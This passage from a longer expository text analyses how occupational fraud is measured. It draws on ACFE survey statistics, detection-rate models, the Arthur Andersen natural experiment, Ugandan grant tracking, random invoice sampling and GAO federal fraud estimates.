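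Employees supplied 55 per cent of the tips, customers 21 per cent and vendors 11 per cent, while 14 per cent were anonymous. So most of the people who exposed a fraud were not doing so as part of their job. The models of collusion have one supervisor whom the agent can bribe. In a real company, the agent would also have to worry about the storeman who never saw the bolts arrive and the rival supplier who keeps losing contracts. She cannot easily bribe people when she does not know what they have noticed. However, when whistleblowers went to a person instead of a formal channel such as a hotline, they chose their direct supervisor more often than anyone else (32 per cent), and that supervisor might be taking part in the fraud.

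The median duration varies with the method of detection:

| How the fraud came to light | Median duration |
|---|---|
| Surveillance or monitoring | 6 months |
| Automated monitoring of transactions or data | 7 months |
| Account reconciliation | 8 months |
| Tip, internal audit, management review or document examination | 12 months |
| External audit | 18 months |
| Notification by law enforcement | 24 months |

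The ACFE infers that organisations that look for fraud can uncover it up to four times as fast as those that wait to hear of it. The gap probably exaggerates the benefit of looking. Schemes that victims learn of from the police have already got past the victims' own reviews, reconciliations and staff, so they tend to be the ones that are hard to find. Surveillance may mostly catch theft that a camera can see. A company with better cameras would not necessarily find a well-hidden kickback in six months instead of two years.

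Examiners recognised at least one of 20 listed behavioural warning signs in perpetrators in 84 per cent of cases. The most common was living beyond one's means, at 39 per cent, followed by financial difficulties at 29 per cent and an unusually close association with a vendor or customer at 17 per cent. The close association appeared in 29 per cent of corruption cases.

The survey has no comparison group of honest employees, so these percentages cannot show how useful the signs are. Suppose that 20 in every 1,000 employees steal, and that 39 per cent of thieves and 20 per cent of everyone else live beyond their means. A company with 1,000 employees that investigated everyone living beyond their means would look at about 8 thieves and 196 honest people. Each suspect would have a 4 per cent chance of being guilty, compared with 2 per cent for an employee picked at random. The 20 per cent figure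 for honest employees is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. Examiners also filled in the list after they knew who was guilty, when expensive spending looks more suspicious.

A clean history is only weak evidence that an employee is honest. Among perpetrators whose background the examiners knew, 88 per cent had never been charged with or convicted of fraud. Employers had run background checks on 64 per cent of the perpetrators before hiring them, and 88 per cent of those checks raised no concern. Most honest people would pass such checks too, so the checks do little to help an employer decide whom to trust.

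### What happens after discovery

Fifty-six per cent of the victims recovered nothing, 29 per cent recovered part of the loss and 15 per cent recovered all of it. Most organisations therefore end up losing about as much as they had lost at discovery, plus what they spend on investigators and lawyers.

The low recovery rate also weakens deterrence. The earlier version of Becker and Stigler's condition assumed that an agent who is caught gives back what she took. If she keeps the benefit b even when she is caught, for example because she has already spent the money, the wage premium that keeps her honest rises from b(1 − p)/p to b/p, where p is the chance of being caught. If b is $50,000 and p is one in three, the premium rises from $100,000 to $150,000.

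Punishment is likely but far from certain. Victims dismissed 68 per cent of perpetrators overall but only 52 per cent of owners and executives, which may partly reflect that an owner would have to dismiss himself. Twelve per cent of owners and executives received no internal punishment, compared with 2 per cent of managers and 2 per cent of employees. Victims referred 54 per cent of cases to law enforcement, and 72 per cent of those referrals ended in a guilty or no-contest plea or a conviction at trial. These figures imply a criminal conviction in about two cases in five. Court records would therefore miss most of the frauds in the survey, which already leaves out any case without an identified culprit.

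Organizations that did not report the fraud to the police often had reasons unrelated to whether the employee was guilty. Of these organizations, 51 per cent thought internal discipline was enough, 35 per cent feared bad publicity, and only 9 per cent cited a lack of evidence.

### The chance of discovery from month to month

The durations allow a test of a very simple model, in which every running scheme has the same chance h of coming to light each month, however long it has already lasted. The share still running after t months is then (1 − h)^t. If half the schemes survive 12 months:

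(1 − h)¹² = 1/2, so h = 1 − (1/2)^(1/12) ≈ 0.056

That is a chance of 5.6 per cent a month. The model predicts that a quarter of schemes will last more than 24 months and an eighth more than 36. The ACFE groups its cases by duration, which makes it possible to compare the whole distribution:

| Duration | Constant chance of 5.6% a month | Survey | Median loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months or less | 29% | 33% | $40,000 |
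| 7–12 months | 21% | 23% | $100,000 |
| 13–18 months | 15% | 9% | $150,000 |
| 19–24 months | 10% | 13% | $168,000 |
| 25–36 months | 12.5% | 9% | $250,000 |
| 37–48 months | 6% | 4% | $429,000 |
| 49–60 months | 3% | 4% | $800,000 |
| More than 60 months | 3% | 5% | $1,115,000 |

In the survey, 22 per cent of cases lasted more than 24 months and 13 per cent lasted more than 36. The model predicted 25 and 12.5 per cent, which is a good fit for a model with one parameter. The fit is worst in the second year, where the survey has fewer cases of 13 to 18 months than predicted and more of 19 to 24. Examiners probably rounded, since someone unsure when a fraud began is more likely to write "two years" than "20 months".

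Rounding also makes the fit look slightly better than it is. The median is 12 months, yet 56 per cent of cases lasted 12 months or less, which is possible only if many examiners answered exactly 12. Fitting the model to that 56 per cent instead of the median raises h to 6.6 per cent a month. The model then predicts that 19 per cent of schemes will last more than two years, 9 per cent more than three and 2 per cent more than five. The survey found higher percentages for all three durations.

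Year by year, too, the chance of discovery seems to fall somewhat as a scheme gets older. Victims discovered 56 per cent of the schemes in their first year. Of the schemes still undiscovered at the start of each later year, they discovered 50 per cent in the second year, 41 per cent in the third, 31 per cent in the fourth and 44 per cent in the fifth. The later figures are rough because they rest on small, rounded percentages.

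This can happen without thieves getting better at hiding if schemes differ from the start, because the easily noticed ones are found first. Differences in rank alone would explain much of it. If employees, managers and owners or executives each had a constant chance of discovery that matched their own median duration (8, 14 and 23 months), and were mixed in the survey's proportions, 26 per cent of schemes would last more than two years, 14 per cent more than three and 5 per cent more than five. The two-year figure is slightly too high, but the mixture correctly predicts the share of very long cases, which a single rate of 5.6 per cent did not.

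With a roughly constant monthly chance of detection, an old scheme is about as likely to be caught soon as a new one. Under the simple model, a fraud that has run for three years still has an even chance of lasting another 12 months. The average scheme lasts 1/0.056, or about 18 months, which is longer than the median because a few schemes go on for years. At the survey's median rate of $9,400 a month, an 18-month scheme would cost about $170,000, but the mean loss is more than eight times that. If monthly losses were unrelated to duration, they would have to average about $80,000 to produce that mean. So either a small number of schemes have very high monthly losses, or schemes with higher monthly losses also tend to last longer. The figures for executives suggest that both are true.

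The median losses in the table grow roughly in proportion to duration. Dividing each median by the midpoint of its duration range gives about $8,000 to $15,000 a month for every group up to five years, so longer schemes generally did not take money more slowly. The figures for the shortest frauds may be misleading, because a two-month fraud would be a respondent's largest case only if it took money quickly. The data also cover only discovered frauds, and including undiscovered ones would lower the calculated chance of discovery.

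### Do controls make losses smaller?

For each of 18 anti-fraud controls, the ACFE compared victims that had it when the fraud took place with victims that did not. Median losses were lower with every one of them:

| Control | Median loss with / without | Median duration with / without |
|---|---|---|
| Management review | $84,000 / $186,000 | 10 / 18 months |
| Proactive data monitoring | $70,000 / $150,000 | 9 / 16 months |
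| Surprise audits | $74,000 / $149,000 | 8 / 16 months |
| Code of conduct | $100,000 / $200,000 | 12 / 18 months |
| Hotline | $100,000 / $150,000 | 12 / 17 months |
| Employee support programmes | $80,000 / $125,000 | 12 / 12 months |

On its web page for the survey, the ACFE describes controls as "associated with" lower losses, but the full document states in one place that having a control reduced losses by more than a third on average. Comparing organisations with and without a control cannot establish this, because they also differ in many other ways. For example, 52 per cent of victim organisations with at least 100 employees had surprise audits, compared with 16 per cent of smaller ones.

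Some of the differences in the table may not be caused by the controls themselves. A code of conduct is associated with 50 per cent lower losses, the same reduction as for surprise audits. A document that most people read once could have as much effect as a surprise audit, but it is more likely that organisations without a code are badly run in other ways. Employee support programmes are associated with 36 per cent lower losses but no difference in duration. They might relieve the money troubles that lead some people to steal more, or they might simply be more common at well-managed employers.

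Better detection can also lower the median loss without reducing actual losses. Suppose two companies each suffer frauds of $20,000, $100,000 and $500,000. One monitors its data and finds all three, so its median loss is $100,000, while the other never notices the smallest and has a median of $300,000. This effect is probably smaller in the survey, because examiners report only their largest case, but it works in the same direction as the reported benefit.

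By the ACFE's figures, a fraud at an organisation with fraud awareness training was about 1.2 times as likely to be exposed by an employee's tip as a fraud at an organisation without it. The ACFE reports that employees with training were more than twice as likely to submit such a tip, because 71 per cent of employee whistleblowers had received training and 29 per cent had not. But 67 per cent of the victim organisations provided training, so about 67 per cent of the whistleblowers would have had it even if it made no difference.

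Controls such as regular checks very likely still help, because they should uncover some schemes that would otherwise have continued, which limits the loss. Measuring how much they help requires experiments in which some people face a check and otherwise similar people do not.

### Changes since 2016

The median loss was $150,000 in the 2016 edition and fell to $130,000, $125,000 and $117,000 in the next three. It rose to $145,000 in 2024, which the ACFE attributes to the Covid-19 pandemic, and fell to $104,000 in the latest edition. These figures are not adjusted for inflation, so the real decline over the decade is larger. The median duration fell from 18 months in 2016 to 16, 14 and then 12, and has been 12 months in each of the last three editions.

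The monthly rate has changed less. It was $8,300 in both the 2020 edition and the ACFE's *Report to the Nations 2022* (2022), $9,900 in the ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024) and $9,400 in 2026. The fall in losses since 2016 is therefore probably due more to earlier discovery than to thieves taking less each month, although there is no comparable rate for the first two editions. The share of cases lasting more than two years also fell, from 29 per cent in 2020 to 26 per cent in 2024 and 22 per cent in 2026.

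Part of the change may come from who answered the survey. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of cases from the United States and Canada rose from 38 to 43 per cent, while the share from the Asia-Pacific region, where losses are higher, fell from 11 to 7 per cent. The means do not settle this, because they were not calculated in the same way. The mean appears to have fallen from $2.75 million in the ACFE's *Report to the Nations* (2018) to $1,457,000, but the ACFE capped only the top 1 per cent of cases for the 2018 edition, so much of the apparent fall could be due to the stricter cap used for the later figure.

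### Five per cent of revenue

The survey's best-known figure, that a typical organisation loses 5 per cent of its revenue to fraud each year, comes from examiners' opinions, not from the survey's cases. The ACFE explained in 2018 that it asks examiners what percentage they believe is lost and publishes the median answer, which it described as a general estimate. The question also covers more than occupational fraud. The Journal of Accountancy reported that examiners surveyed for an earlier edition had estimated losses to "all types of fraud", which would include fraud by customers, suppliers and strangers.

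Examiners' answer was already 5 per cent in 2010, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Keeping Fraud in the Cross Hairs* (2010), and it is still 5 per cent in 2026, while the median loss per case has moved up and down by tens of thousands of dollars. Fraud may have kept pace with revenue over those 16 years, but examiners may also be repeating a figure they have read.

For the 2026 edition, the ACFE applied this percentage to gross world product, which was $110.98 trillion in 2024, and obtained a global loss of more than $5.5 trillion. But revenue is not the same as product. If a farmer sells wheat for $30, a miller sells the flour made from it for $60, and a baker sells the bread for $100, their revenues add up to $190, but the product is only $100, because it counts the wheat and flour once. Five per cent of revenue is $9.50, and 5 per cent of product is $5. On the other hand, some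 of world product, such as free government services, brings in no sales revenue. The $5.5 trillion was therefore calculated by multiplying an opinion about the percentage of revenue lost by world product, and it should carry very little weight.

In a separate survey of US public companies, respondents with direct knowledge of revenue and known fraud gave lower figures. They reported a median loss from all known fraud of 1.07 per cent of revenue in 2023 and 1.06 per cent in 2024, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *How the fraud risk landscape is evolving*. The Ohio Society of CPAs' *Fraud costs public companies an estimated 2.5% of revenue* (2025) reported that the survey's 369 participants estimated the full cost, including undetected fraud, at 2.5 per cent.

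Respondents' estimates of fraud losses at a typical company varied with their role. In the ACFE's *The Impact of Fraud At US Public Companies 2025 Benchmarking Report* (2025), board and audit committee members estimated 2 per cent, employees 3 per cent, and outsiders such as consultants, external auditors and regulators 4 per cent. The ACFE suggests that respondents may believe a lot of fraud goes undetected, or that other companies lose more than their own. Outsiders see more companies than employees do, but many arrive because something has already gone wrong.

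In the 2026 survey, the median loss among organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion was $145,000 and the mean was $1,773,000. These figures are based on the largest case each examiner had seen in nearly two years. A company with $1 billion in revenue that lost 5 per cent of it would lose $50 million a year, equal to about 345 frauds of the median size or 28 of the mean size. Fraud by outsiders would make up some of the $50 million. The rest would have to come from a very large number of employee schemes, or from a few far larger than the ones examiners usually report.

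## How much diversion is never discovered

The ACFE's median duration of 12 months covers only discovered schemes. Suppose companies discover half of all schemes, each after exactly 12 months, and never discover the rest. The recorded median would be 12 months, as it would if they discovered every scheme or only one in ten. We therefore can't infer from recorded durations how much diversion is never discovered.

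Counting undiscovered schemes can greatly raise the estimated average loss. If half of all schemes are discovered, after a year on average, and the rest run for five years until the thief changes jobs, then at $5,000 a month the average recorded loss is $60,000 but the average over all schemes is $180,000. The estimated chance of discovery also falls. The earlier estimate of 5.6 per cent a month came from a record in which half the schemes had ended by 12 months. If that record contains only half of all schemes, victims discovered just a quarter of the total in the first year, which is a chance of about 2.4 per cent a month.

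Statisticians call this problem selection, because whether a case enters the data depends on the thing they want to measure. A related problem, truncation, arises when cases beyond some limit cannot appear in the data. A company that opened two years ago cannot have discovered a scheme that lasted three years. If its typical thief would go unnoticed for five years, its files will contain only the few thieves it caught within two, and it may conclude that its checks catch thieves quickly.

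The relationship between the record and the truth is simple enough:

recorded frequency = true frequency × probability of discovery

If a company catches 2 per cent of its managers stealing, and it catches one thief in three, then 6 per cent of its managers steal. But the company needs evidence other than the list of discovered cases to estimate the probability of discovery.

### The collapse of Arthur Andersen

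Researchers can estimate that probability by finding a group that was inspected unusually closely for reasons unrelated to its own conduct. Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest audit firms in the United States, audited Enron, an energy company whose accounting scandal broke in late 2001. Andersen collapsed soon afterwards, and its other clients, about a fifth of large listed companies, had to find new auditors. The University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds* describes how Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales used these clients as such a group to estimate how much corporate fraud normally goes undetected.

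They counted frauds that began before 30 November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. The managers responsible could not have foreseen the extra scrutiny, so it cannot have deterred them. The sample contained 353 former Andersen clients and 2,404 other companies, all large.

Let f be the share of companies committing fraud and d the normal probability of detection. Assume that f was the same in both groups, and that the new auditors, regulators, investors and journalists between them exposed every fraud at the former Andersen clients. Then:

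rate at other companies ÷ rate at former Andersen clients = (f × d) ÷ (f × 1) = d

The fraud rate, f, cancels, so we can estimate the share of frauds that ordinary scrutiny finds without knowing how common fraud is. If fraud is discovered at 2 in 100 ordinary companies and 6 in 100 former Andersen clients, ordinary scrutiny finds one fraud in three.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales applied this to four measures of misconduct. In the table, the two columns of rates follow from their case totals and ratios, and the SEC is the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets:

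| Measure | Cases | Rate at other companies | Rate at former Andersen clients | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud that an auditor exposed | 21 | 0.6% | 2.0% | 0.29 |
| Accounting restatements, without clerical errors | 168 | 4.9% | 14.4% | 0.34 |
| Securities class actions | 63 | 2.0% | 4.2% | 0.47 |
| SEC enforcement releases | 59 | 1.9% | 3.7% | 0.52 |

Their preferred estimate is 0.33 (95 per cent interval 0.24 to 0.45). It pools the first two measures, which cover the misconduct that a new auditor is best placed to find. Pooling all four measures gives 0.38. The individual ratios rest on few cases. Of the 21 frauds that auditors exposed, 7 were at former Andersen clients and 14 were elsewhere. If there had been 5 at former Andersen clients instead of 7, the ratio would have been 0.41 instead of 0.29.

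Between 1998 and 2005, 3.4 per cent of large companies in an average year were committing an alleged securities fraud that later led to a class action. Dyck, Morse and Zingales divide this by a detection probability of 0.33 and estimate that about 10 per cent of large listed companies commit such fraud in an average year, with an interval of 7 to 14 per cent. Using the detection probability for class actions themselves, 0.47, would give about 7 per cent. The researchers think 0.47 is too high because class actions include matters such as undisclosed price-fixing, which even a suspicious new auditor would probably miss.

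The evidence supports the assumption that both groups were equally fraudulent to begin with. Before the collapse, Andersen's clients did not look worse than other companies on any of eight measures. They had more debt and worked in a somewhat different mix of industries, but leaving out particular industries or regions hardly changed the results. In 2004–2006, after the extra scrutiny had faded, frauds were discovered about equally often in the two groups, which probably would not have happened if Andersen had attracted dishonest clients.

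The assumption that every fraud at a former Andersen client was discovered is certainly too strong. By one estimate, a quarter of those clients kept the same audit partner, who moved to the new firm with them and had little reason to expose his own mistakes. If only 80 per cent of the frauds at former Andersen clients were discovered, the normal detection probability would be 0.8 × 0.33, or 0.26, which raises the undetected share from 67 to 74 per cent. Enron also made people more suspicious of every company, which raised detection in the comparison group above its normal level. Both errors make the estimated detection probability too high, so Dyck, Morse and Zingales treat two thirds as a lower bound on the undetected share.

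The estimate could also be too high. A new auditor has little to lose by reopening its predecessor's judgements, and after Enron it had good reason to be strict. If it insisted on restatements that an ordinary auditor would have thought unnecessary, some of the extra cases were not frauds. None of the four measures requires proof of intent, and the class actions are allegations that companies settled out of court. Two thirds is a lower bound only if closer scrutiny did not also produce more false alarms.

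Estimates also depend heavily on how fraud is defined. The University of Toronto's summary gives earlier estimates of between 10 and 18 per cent for the share of companies committing fraud. Zakolyukina (2018) used a statistical model of a broader kind of accounting manipulation and estimated that 73 per cent of chief executives engage in it, with a 6 per cent chance of detection.

To estimate the cost, Dyck, Morse and Zingales borrowed two figures from earlier work. A company loses about 25 per cent of its market value when a fraud comes to light, and shareholders lose about 10.9 per cent a year from a fraud that does not. With one third detected, the average cost is:

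0.33 × 25% + 0.67 × 10.9% ≈ 15.6%

If 10 per cent of companies are committing fraud, the annual cost is about 1.6 per cent of the equity value of listed US companies, with an interval of 1.2 to 2.2 per cent. That was $254 billion in 2004 and would have been $830 billion in 2021.

This figure is less reliable than the detection probability. The 25 per cent is almost entirely lost reputation, which is a cost of being found out. If every fraud were detected and nobody changed their behaviour, the formula would raise the cost from 1.6 to 2.5 per cent. The calculation also seems to count the 25 per cent in every year that a fraud runs, although the share price falls only once. If detected frauds typically lasted two years, correcting for this would reduce the total to about 1.1 per cent.

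These are also frauds by companies against investors, not thefts from companies by their staff, so multiplying the ACFE's cases by three would be a mistake. Employers may discover a larger share of thefts because they can inspect their own invoices, which outside shareholders cannot. But they could also discover a smaller share, because hardly anybody watches a purchasing manager, while analysts, lawyers and journalists all watch a large listed company. Detection seems to depend on whether anyone gains by exposing the fraud. The detection probability for class actions was 0.29 among companies with assets of $750 million or less and 0.47 among larger ones, probably because lawyers gain less from suing small companies.

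### Internal records and public enforcement

Companies know about some misconduct that nobody outside them knows about. Soltes (2019), in *The frequency of corporate misconduct*, examined the confidential records of several large multinational companies and found an average of more than two internally substantiated cases per company per week. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Study Finds Major Corporations Engage in Wrongdoing Twice A Week* reports about 121 internal cases a year, compared with one public enforcement case every four years and four months. That is more than 500 internal cases for each public one.

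The companies had discovered every case in their files, but what they did next remains unclear. The figures don't show that companies get away with 499 frauds out of 500, because misconduct is a wider category than diversion, many of the cases may have been too small to interest a regulator, and one enforcement action can cover hundreds of separate payments. The cases are also counted per company, so the number depends on company size. In a company with 100,000 employees, 121 cases a year would be about one for every 800 people.

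Still, the gap is another reason to distrust court records as a measure of diversion. The ACFE's conviction rate of about two in five is probably too high for fraud in general, because the largest cases are most worth prosecuting. Soltes can count only what the companies found, so anything an employee hid successfully is missing from the internal files as well as the public ones.

Researchers without access to such files have to use substitutes. *Corporate Crime and Punishment* points out that the US government measures most other types of crime but not corporate crime, so the paper uses suspicious activity reports, consumer complaints and whistleblower complaints instead. All three had increased over the previous decade. Complaints may have increased because there was more misconduct or because more people knew where to complain.

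### Tracking school grants in Uganda

A principal can measure missing money without catching anyone by comparing what she sent with what arrived. *Local Capture* (Reinikka and Svensson, 2004) did this for a Ugandan government grant meant to cover primary schools' non-wage costs, using a survey of schools to find out how much had reached them. Between 1991 and 1995, schools received on average only 13 per cent of the grant. Most schools received nothing, and local officials and politicians captured most of the money.

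The central government's own data contained no sign of this. Reinikka and Svensson wrote in a later article that the responsible ministry paid out the funds regularly, and that a World Bank analysis had found the distribution of public spending to be neutral. In that article, they put the share reaching the average school in the mid-1990s at about 20 per cent, perhaps because it covers a slightly different period.

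The 13 per cent figure is a share of the central government's contribution to schools' non-wage spending, so it excludes teachers' salaries, a much larger item in most school systems. *Explaining Leakage of Public Funds* (Reinikka and Svensson 2001), an earlier version of the paper, defined leakage as money that officials either used for purposes unrelated to education or took for private gain. An official who spent a school's grant on repairs to the district office therefore counts the same as one who bought himself a car, although only the second committed occupational fraud.

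The average share of its grant that a school received can differ from the share of all grant money that reached schools, because grants depend on the number of pupils. Suppose one school with 900 pupils receives its full grant and nine schools with 100 pupils each receive nothing. The average school receives 10 per cent of its grant, but half the money gets through. Reinikka and Svensson found that leakage varied with the characteristics of schools, so the two figures could differ in their data.

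The comparison also relies on the schools' own evidence. A head teacher who had pocketed the grant would also have reason to report that it never arrived. That would change who took the money, but pupils would still have gone without it.

Comparisons of this kind, which Benjamin Olken later used for road-building in Indonesia, include undiscovered diversion because they don't require anyone to identify a culprit. The Ugandan result is also unusually informative about how much of the money within agents' reach can be lost. Most discovered thieves took a small part of the money they handled, but in Uganda an average of about 87 per cent of a national grant went missing over five years. Little can have prevented officials from taking the money.

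### Checking a random sample of payments

An organisation that cannot trace all its money can check part of it. Suppose a company draws 1,000 invoices at random, worth $2 million in total, and examines the evidence behind each one. It finds that it overpaid 20 of them, by $50,000 in total. The frequency of overpayment is 2 per cent, and the loss rate, as a share of spending, is 2.5 per cent. Because the sample is random, the company can apply these percentages to the invoices it did not check, with a known margin of error. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the frequency is about 1.1 to 2.9 per cent.

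*Measuring the cost of fraud* brings together 132 exercises of this sort from nine countries. The standards for inclusion were much stricter than those of an opinion survey. Each exercise had to use a statistically valid sample, look for evidence of fraud, error or correctness in every case, pass an external check and report its level of confidence and accuracy.

Jim Gee, an accountant, and Mark Button, a criminologist, have published a series of reports on the average losses. An early edition, *The financial cost of fraud*, put the average at just over 4.5 per cent, with two thirds of the exercises between 3 and 9 per cent. Crowe's *The Financial Cost of Fraud* (2017) gives an average of 5.85 per cent of expenditure over 19 years. ICAEW's *Reactive firms are victim to rocketing cost of financial fraud* (2021) gives the 2021 edition's average as 8.58 per cent, while GAO quotes it as 6.4 per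 cent. The higher figure probably covers recent years and the lower one the whole series.

All these percentages combine fraud with error, so they measure something closer to slack than to diversion. They include, for example, the loss when a clerk accidentally pays the same invoice twice. Their denominator is the spending that each organisation chose to test, and the choice is seldom random. Under IPSFF's *Fraud Loss Measurement Framework*, guidance for public bodies, an organisation selects an area of spending, identifies the risks that remain there despite its controls, and then draws a random sample. If organisations select areas that worry them, the results will be higher than for their spending as a whole. The apparent rise from 4.5 to 8.58 per cent could also come from a change in which areas they tested.

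This bias would shrink if everyone had to measure fraud. PKF's *The financial cost of fraud 2015* (2015) notes that in 2014 a UK Cabinet Office taskforce asked every government department to do so. Where nobody has measured it, the amount is unknown. The UK Government Counter Fraud Function's *NZ Fraud Evidence Base* (2021) sensibly separates unknown fraud from detected fraud and from fraud estimated using random samples.

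Checkers also miss fraud in the files they examine. A forged delivery note may look as good as a real one, and a supplier who pays the purchasing manager a kickback will send genuine invoices. A random sample of any size will therefore underestimate fraud that leaves no trace in the file.

### Audits of government purchase cards

US government purchase cards let employees make small purchases without a formal procurement process, which gives many people a little of a purchasing manager's discretion. Spending on the cards grew from $527 million in fiscal year 1993 to $19.3 billion in 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Misuse of Government Purchase Cards* (2010).

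GAO's *Governmentwide Purchase Cards* examined a statistical sample of transactions between July 2005 and June 2006. Auditors asked agencies for documents proving that somebody had properly authorised each purchase and that someone other than the cardholder had received and signed for the goods. GAO estimated that nearly 41 per cent of transactions failed at least one test.

A transaction can fail a test without any money being lost, and GAO did not design the work to measure the extent of fraud. The 41 per cent is also a share of transactions, not of dollars, so a missing signature on a $60 purchase counts as much as one on a $2,000 purchase. American City & County's *Federal employees waste millions on unauthorized credit-card purchases* nevertheless applied the 41 per cent to almost $14 billion of transactions over $50, which could mislead readers into concluding that nearly $6 billion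 was improper.

The result suggests that in up to 41 per cent of transactions, a cardholder could have bought something for herself without a second person noticing. The true share is probably lower, since some managers will have checked the purchase without keeping the paperwork. The result does not show how many cardholders took the opportunity.

GAO also searched the data for suspicious transactions to find examples of fraud and abuse. The same mix of methods had caused a dispute over an earlier audit. Nextgov's *DHS disputes GAO card audit* (2006) reported that the Department of Homeland Security objected because the abuses involved less than 1 per cent of its card transactions. GAO officials said they had not set out to assess the extent of fraudulent use.

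The department's percentage is nearly meaningless if it was calculated by dividing the number of abuses auditors found by the total number of transactions. Suppose auditors examine 200 transactions out of 100,000 and find 20 abuses. Dividing 20 by 100,000 gives 0.02 per cent, which counts the 99,800 unexamined transactions as clean. Dividing 20 by 200 gives 10 per cent, which is a fair estimate only if the auditors picked the transactions at random. If they picked transactions that looked suspicious, neither percentage is a reliable estimate of the department's rate of abuse.

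### The estimate of federal fraud losses

GAO's later report *Fraud Risk Management* (2024) estimates that the whole federal government loses between $233 billion and $521 billion a year directly to fraud, based on data for fiscal years 2018 to 2022. That is about 3 to 7 per cent of obligations, the sums the government legally commits itself to pay, which averaged almost $8 trillion a year. The estimate includes fraud by benefit claimants, contractors and other outsiders as well as employees, but it excludes tax revenue and any state or local fraud that federal authorities did not investigate and report.

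Courts and other adjudicators confirmed only $4.41 billion to $7.31 billion of fraud a year over the same period, 1 to 3 per cent of the estimated total. That count is incomplete. For fiscal year 2021, the Department of Defense reported no confirmed fraud to the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), although the department's inspector general had reported at least $1.1 billion to another body.

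To estimate total fraud from confirmed fraud, GAO used a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws values for uncertain quantities at random and collects the results. GAO obtained data from the inspectors general of 12 agencies that account for about 90 per cent of all obligations. For each agency, the simulation drew a number of adjudicated frauds from the range in the data, drew a loss for each and added up the losses. It then did the same for three categories of suspected fraud: cases that led to some remedy without a finding of guilt, cases that investigators looked into but that led to no remedy, and cases that nobody fully investigated. Where an agency had no dollar figures for a category, GAO scaled the average loss from the category before it. The simulation ran 1,000 times, and the published range covers the middle 90 per cent of the results.

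GAO had no data on undetected fraud, so its main assumption was that undetected fraud is as frequent as suspected fraud, with a smaller average loss. This implies that about half of all frauds are never discovered, as in the invented example of the 12-month median. GAO tried 12 versions of this step and got broadly similar totals, but their agreement is only weak support because they all derived undetected fraud from detected fraud. The published range reflects the uncertainty within the model, and GAO acknowledges that the true figure could lie outside that range.

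GAO also argues that its result is in line with other estimates, including the ACFE's 5 per cent, which is an opinion, and Gee and Button's 6.4 per cent, which counts error as well as fraud. Some of this agreement was built into the model, because GAO consulted 46 such studies while designing it and adjusted its settings for an agency when the interim results differed materially from what was already known.

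OMB agreed that the government should collect better data but called the estimate implausible. It argued that interest on the public debt and other large parts of the budget carry little or no risk of fraud, so the fraud rate in the remaining programmes would have to be extremely high for the estimate to be right. GAO replied that OMB had no data to show which spending was safe, that the upper end of the range applies to high-risk periods such as the pandemic, and that nobody should apply a government-wide percentage to individual programmes.

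GAO is right that the average does not reveal the rate in any one programme, but OMB's arithmetic holds for the programmes taken together. If half of obligations were free of fraud, an overall loss of 3 to 7 per cent would require a loss of 6 to 14 per cent in the other half. GAO had used statistical sampling to estimate that 11 to 15 per cent of unemployment insurance payments between April 2020 and May 2023 were fraudulent, but that programme was under exceptional strain. The top of the range therefore looks high for an ordinary year, and the bottom is more plausible.

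The upper end is also more than twice the government's $247 billion estimate of improper payments for fiscal year 2022, even though every fraudulent payment is improper. The fraud estimate can be higher because agencies estimate improper payments only for certain programmes, and their reviewers check whether a document is present but not necessarily whether it is genuine.

GAO has not revised the figure, and repeated the same range in *Nine Ways Congress Can Combat Fraud in the Federal Government* on 1 September 2026. Later that month, GAO's *Tax Fraud* separately estimated the loss of revenue, which the 2024 work had left out, at $116 billion to $304 billion a year, or about 2 to 6 per cent of the tax owed. Reilly, in *Tax fraud could cost US more than $300 billion annually, GAO finds*, reported that the chief executive of the Internal Revenue Service considers GAO's definition of fraud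 too broad, because other kinds of non-compliance could explain some of the losses. In any case, the tax estimate does not measure diversion by agents, because taxpayers who hide income are keeping their own money from the government, not money that somebody entrusted to them.

### Why the percentages cannot be averaged

It is tempting to combine all these results into one typical rate of loss:

| Evidence | What it counts | Denominator | Result |
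|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck, Morse and Zingales | Fall in market value due to alleged securities fraud | Equity value of listed US companies | 1.6% a year |
| Reinikka and Svensson | Grant money that did not reach schools | One Ugandan grant programme | 87% |
| Crowe | Fraud and error | Spending in the areas tested | 5.85% |
| GAO on purchase cards | Purchases that failed a basic control | Card transactions | 41% |
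| GAO on federal fraud | Fraud by anyone, including undetected fraud | Federal obligations | 3–7% |

Taking 5 per cent for the last row, the average is 28 per cent, but this average is meaningless because the 41 per cent is not a loss and the other figures are shares of different totals. Even ranking those other figures can mislead. If a company spends $100 million a year and its shares are worth $300 million, a loss of 1.6 per cent of its equity value is $4.8 million, or 4.8 per cent of its spending. Measured that way, the loss is above the low end of GAO's range, although 1.6 per cent looks lower.

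Even if every figure were converted to a share of spending, a simple average would mislead, because it ignores how much money each percentage applies to. If a $10 million grant loses 87 per cent and a $1 billion budget loses 3 per cent, the simple average is 45 per cent, but the combined loss is $38.7 million out of $1.01 billion, or 3.8 per cent. The figures would also still cover different things, since some include honest mistakes, some include strangers who never held a position of trust, and the Andersen figure includes the damage done by exposure.

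Combining two measurements of fraud is useful when they cover the same money and the same conduct. The purchasing manager's factory spends $4.8 million a year on parts. If a random sample of invoices suggested that 2 per cent of this was lost to fraud, the loss would be $96,000 a year. If the company's investigations had been finding $32,000 a year, they would be discovering about a third of the fraud by value. The company would still be missing any kickback hidden inside a believable price. To find one, it would need to know what other buyers pay for the same parts.

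## Slack in procurement, budgets and executive pay

Italian public bodies buy many of the same goods separately, so researchers can compare the prices they pay. Bandiera, Prat and Valletti (2009), in *Active and passive waste in government spending*, compared prices for standardised goods and found that some bodies systematically paid more than others for equivalent items. The differences were related to how the bodies were governed. This comparison does not depend on anyone being accused of fraud, so it includes slack that the ACFE's survey omits.

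### Active and passive waste

A purchase's price alone does not show why it was expensive. Bandiera and colleagues distinguish active waste, which benefits the official who makes the decision (through a bribe, for example), from passive waste, which does not (as when red tape raises the price).

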